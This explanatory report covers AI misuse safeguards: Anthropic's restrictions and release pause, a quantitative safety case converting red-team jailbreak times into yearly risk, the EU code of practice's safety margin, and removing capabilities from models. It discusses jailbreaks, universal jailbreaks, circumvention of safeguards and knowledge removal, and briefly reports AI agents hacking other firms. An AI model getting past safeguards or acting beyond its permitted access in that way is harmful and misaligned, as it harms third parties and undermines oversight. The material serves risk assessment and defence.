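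Fable 5 still does not do professional work in virology, toxicology or molecular design, and these requests now go to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's reason is that such work can look much the same whether the aim is a medicine or a weapon. To develop a live vaccine, for example, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. A rule based only on the text of a request cannot distinguish between two people who ask the same question, so the company plans to give verified researchers access through separate programmes.

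### Holding back the next models

In August Anthropic defended its broad filters by saying that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed Fable 5's public release by weeks or months. On 30 November, however, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the pause will last until Anthropic has better internal systems for flagging harmful use.

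Amodei also delayed the start of training for the next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. He said no specific incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He might extend it if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). More than 100 technical employees are moving to alignment and related work. The models already on sale remain available (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*), so the pause doesn't change how hard Fable 5 is to break.

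Withholding a model protects against jailbreaks by the public more reliably than a wide filter, because people can't prompt a model they can't reach. But it also denies the model to legitimate users, and it hinders attackers less as rival models catch up. The published condition for ending the pause is better filters, with no stated threshold for miss rate, effort needed to break them, or severity.

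## A safety case and a European code that turn ratings into accepted risk

A developer who knows that an expert needs seven hours to get past a model's safeguards still has to decide whether to release the model. That depends on how many people would make the effort, what they would do with the help, and how much harm is acceptable. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could calculate an answer. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for advanced AI models commit to reaching an answer with a safety margin, but can choose their own method.

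A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes cases where the developer argues that a model can't do serious harm from cases where the developer argues that safeguards stop people from misusing a model that can. Clymer and colleagues wrote an example of the second kind for an imaginary AI assistant that runs on its developer's own servers. The developer has to show that the expected harm stays below a threshold.

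### From jailbreaking time to successful attacks

The example covers novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Experts write a set of harmful requests that such a person would need answered, and red teamers try to get the answers. The developer records how many requests each red teamer got answers to after a given amount of time spent getting past the safeguards.

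An "uplift model" converts that time into risk. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year, $a$, and the damage from each success, $D$. They also estimate how long people persist and how the chance of success grows with time. The yearly risk is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance that an attempt lasting time $t$ succeeds and $f_T(t)$ describes how long attempts last. The developer calculates this once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

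Safeguards enter the calculation as lost time. If an attacker makes $Q$ requests a day and loses $E(r)$ days to the safeguards over $r$ requests, then

$$p_{\text{protected}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{unprotected}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

The attacker reaches the same chance of success as before, but later, and some people give up first.

In an example with invented numbers, ten people a year make an attempt. Six give up after one month, three after three months and one after a year. Without AI, their chance of success is zero for the first two months, then rises by half a percentage point a month. With the assistant but no safeguards, it is zero for the first half month, then rises by two points a month. They make one request a day, and the red team finds that the safeguards add two days to each request, so three months of work achieves only what one month would without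 safeguards.

| | Chance after 1 month (6 people) | After 3 months (3 people) | After 12 months (1 person) | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 0.5% | 5% | 0.065 |
| Unprotected assistant | 1% | 5% | 23% | 0.44 |
| Protected assistant | 0% | 1% | 7% | 0.10 |

The protected assistant adds 0.035 successes a year, or one about every 29 years. If the threshold is 0.05, or one every 20 years, the developer can release it. Without safeguards, the assistant would add 0.375 a year, more than seven times the threshold.

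### Account bans and patches

Bans would interrupt the red team's work, so Clymer and colleagues measure the effect of bans separately. Red teamers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when they would have lost one and adds the delay to their time. A second team measures how long it takes to open a new account despite identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that testers can't use. Suppose attackers lose an account every five requests and need five days to replace it. Bans then cause one of the two extra days per request. If attackers can buy replacement accounts instantly, the assistant adds 0.105 successes a year, about twice the threshold.

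Patches matter because they force an attacker to search again instead of reusing a universal jailbreak. Suppose an attacker spends half a month finding one and loses no time after that. The assistant then adds 0.275 successes a year, even though half a month is far longer than the seven hours AISI's expert needed. In the paper's example, the developer retrains the model and its filters every 24 hours on jailbreaks that the filters caught or that people reported.

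Patching is awkward to test because a red teamer with a universal jailbreak could finish the whole list of requests before the next patch. The experts in the example say a real novice could use at most three answers a day, so during the test the developer patches after every three answered requests or after 24 hours, whichever comes first. Patching can still fail in practice if the filters miss a jailbreak and nobody reports it.

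The red team keeps working after the release, and the developer promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the forecast risk approaches the threshold. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices need time to use the model's help. Schwartau's rule for burglar alarms applies here too, with the attacker's remaining work as the delay. A month also seems realistic, since Anthropic had a new filter for Fable 5 in less than three weeks in June 2026. The argument fails if an attacker can cause serious harm within days of a jailbreak, and Clymer and colleagues don't solve that case.

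### The inputs nobody can measure well

Small changes to the invented example can reverse the decision:

| Change | Successes the assistant adds per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.035 |
| One of the three-month attackers persists for a year | 0.05 |
| 20 people a year try instead of 10 | 0.07 |
| Safeguards cost real attackers one extra day per request instead of two | 0.105 |
| Everyone has a jailbreak that always works | 0.375 |

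The developer has the most control over the red team. Clymer and colleagues recommend hiring people with a record of getting past safeguards, paying them bonuses for success and making sure they own no shares in the company. The team must also have at least as much money, information and access as a novice would. For instance, it can buy jailbreaks on black markets.

This is a reasonable standard for a novice who works alone, but it is of little use for judging the risk from skilled attackers. The safety case excludes them at the start, on the claim that the assistant adds significant risk only by helping novices. But experts can also share jailbreaks with novices. The estimate then holds only if the red team finds those jailbreaks about as soon as the novices do.

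The number of attackers and their persistence are harder to check. The example supports these inputs only with "expert assessment", and experts have few past attempts to learn from. The simulation also assumes that a public jailbreak doesn't change how many people try, though it might well attract more. Cox objected to the terrorism formula because it ignored this kind of dependence. If the number of attempts doubled when a jailbreak spread, the last figure in the table would rise to 0.75, and the developer would have less than three months to respond.

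Clymer and colleagues call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but think an uncertain model is generally better than none. One remedy is to choose cautious values, though they warn that too much caution leads to false alarms. In the example, doubling the number of attempts and halving the time lost to safeguards is enough to raise the added risk to 0.21, six times the original estimate. The decision then depends mostly on how cautious the developer chose to be. The developer also has a financial interest in the result and usually picks the experts.

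The result therefore can't be compared to a bridge's failure rate, which rests on measured loads and strengths. The second significant digit of 0.035 is not reliable. The calculation is more useful in reverse. With the other inputs fixed, the assistant stays below the threshold if no more than 14 people a year make an attempt. Outsiders can dispute that number without accepting any forecast of attackers' behavior.

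Writing the assumptions down also makes it clear what has to change after a break. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the developer has to replace the old figure for lost time and recalculate the risk. A developer that has only described its safeguards as robust has no figure to replace, so it can keep making the same claim.

### The safety margin in the European code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the code of practice is a voluntary way to meet them. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out its safety and security commitments in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. They expected these commitments to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

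A developer that signs the code must define measurable levels of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and explain which it considers acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers choose their own tolerance for risk but have to fix it in advance, so they can't relax it when a release approaches. Developers then compare the estimated risk with their criteria, "incorporating a safety margin".

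This margin is the gap between the estimated risk and the highest risk the developer will accept, which are 0.035 and 0.05 in the invented example. It is much closer to an engineer's safety margin than to Anthropic's classifier safety margin, which consists of blocked requests. It has to allow for a model becoming more capable after the assessment, for tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do, and for "mitigations being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted", so the drafters clearly had attackers in mind.

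Before release, the developer must give the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, a detailed justification that includes the margin and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. The tests behind it must

- match the skill of the relevant attackers at getting a model to perform,
- check the safeguards against jailbreaking, and
- consider how likely the safeguards are to become less effective.

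Independent evaluators normally have to test the model too. The developer has to update the justification if something seriously undermines it, and generally has to send a new report every six months for its most capable models. A developer that finds the risk unacceptable must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, or improve its safeguards and assess the risk again.

These duties are demanding, but the code sets no minimum size or unit for the margin. It must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose". Developers may also express risk in words. If a developer rates a risk as "moderate" and its limit is "high", the margin between them has no numerical value. The public may not learn what the margin is, because developers have to publish only summaries, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk.

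The drafters were much more precise about theft. Developers must protect a model's weights against outsiders comparable to about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spending several months and up to €1 million. A laboratory could test against this threat model. For jailbreaks, the developer chooses which attackers are relevant. One company could assume Clymer's novice with less than $30,000 and another a well-funded team. Both could report a comfortable margin, but the two margins would not be comparable.

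The drafters could have specified a minimum attacker for jailbreaks, as they did for theft, and left the size of the margin open. A fixed number might have been a mistake, because tests and attacks change quickly.

### Enforcement in late 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The code's drafters had called for a safety unit of 100.

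The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of the most advanced models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

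In October Euronews reported that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Some procedural rules for fines were still in draft that month (Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*), and in late November the Commission was still questioning both companies (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The investigation concerns what the companies' own agents did, so it may not settle how large a margin a developer needs against people who jailbreak a model.

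### Reducing what a break releases

A developer who accepts that somebody will get past the safeguards can also try to reduce the resulting harm. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* suggests strengthening the likely targets, for example by using AI to find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure. Another approach is to keep dangerous skills out of the model. Clymer and colleagues call this shaping a model's capabilities, as opposed to controlling who can use them.

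Shaping matters most for open-weight models, whose safeguards people can remove. Before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in autumn 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed hacking data from the model's training material and said it had reduced the model's hacking skills (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

Such cuts are probably limited, since much of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary programming. Clymer and colleagues consider it an open question whether removing data works for such dual-use knowledge. They also note that people can get around current methods for removing knowledge from a trained model. Someone who has the weights could try to restore the missing skills by training the model further.

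The uplift model gives a rough idea of how large a reduction would have to be. In the invented example, the unprotected assistant leads to 0.44 successes a year. If removing dangerous material from its training prevented a tenth of them, the added risk after a complete break would fall from 0.375 to 0.331, still far above the threshold of 0.05. To stay below the threshold with no working safeguards, the developer would have to cut the attackers' chance of success by about three quarters. Even a small reduction has one advantage over a filter, though, because a jailbreak can't bring out a skill that the model never learned.
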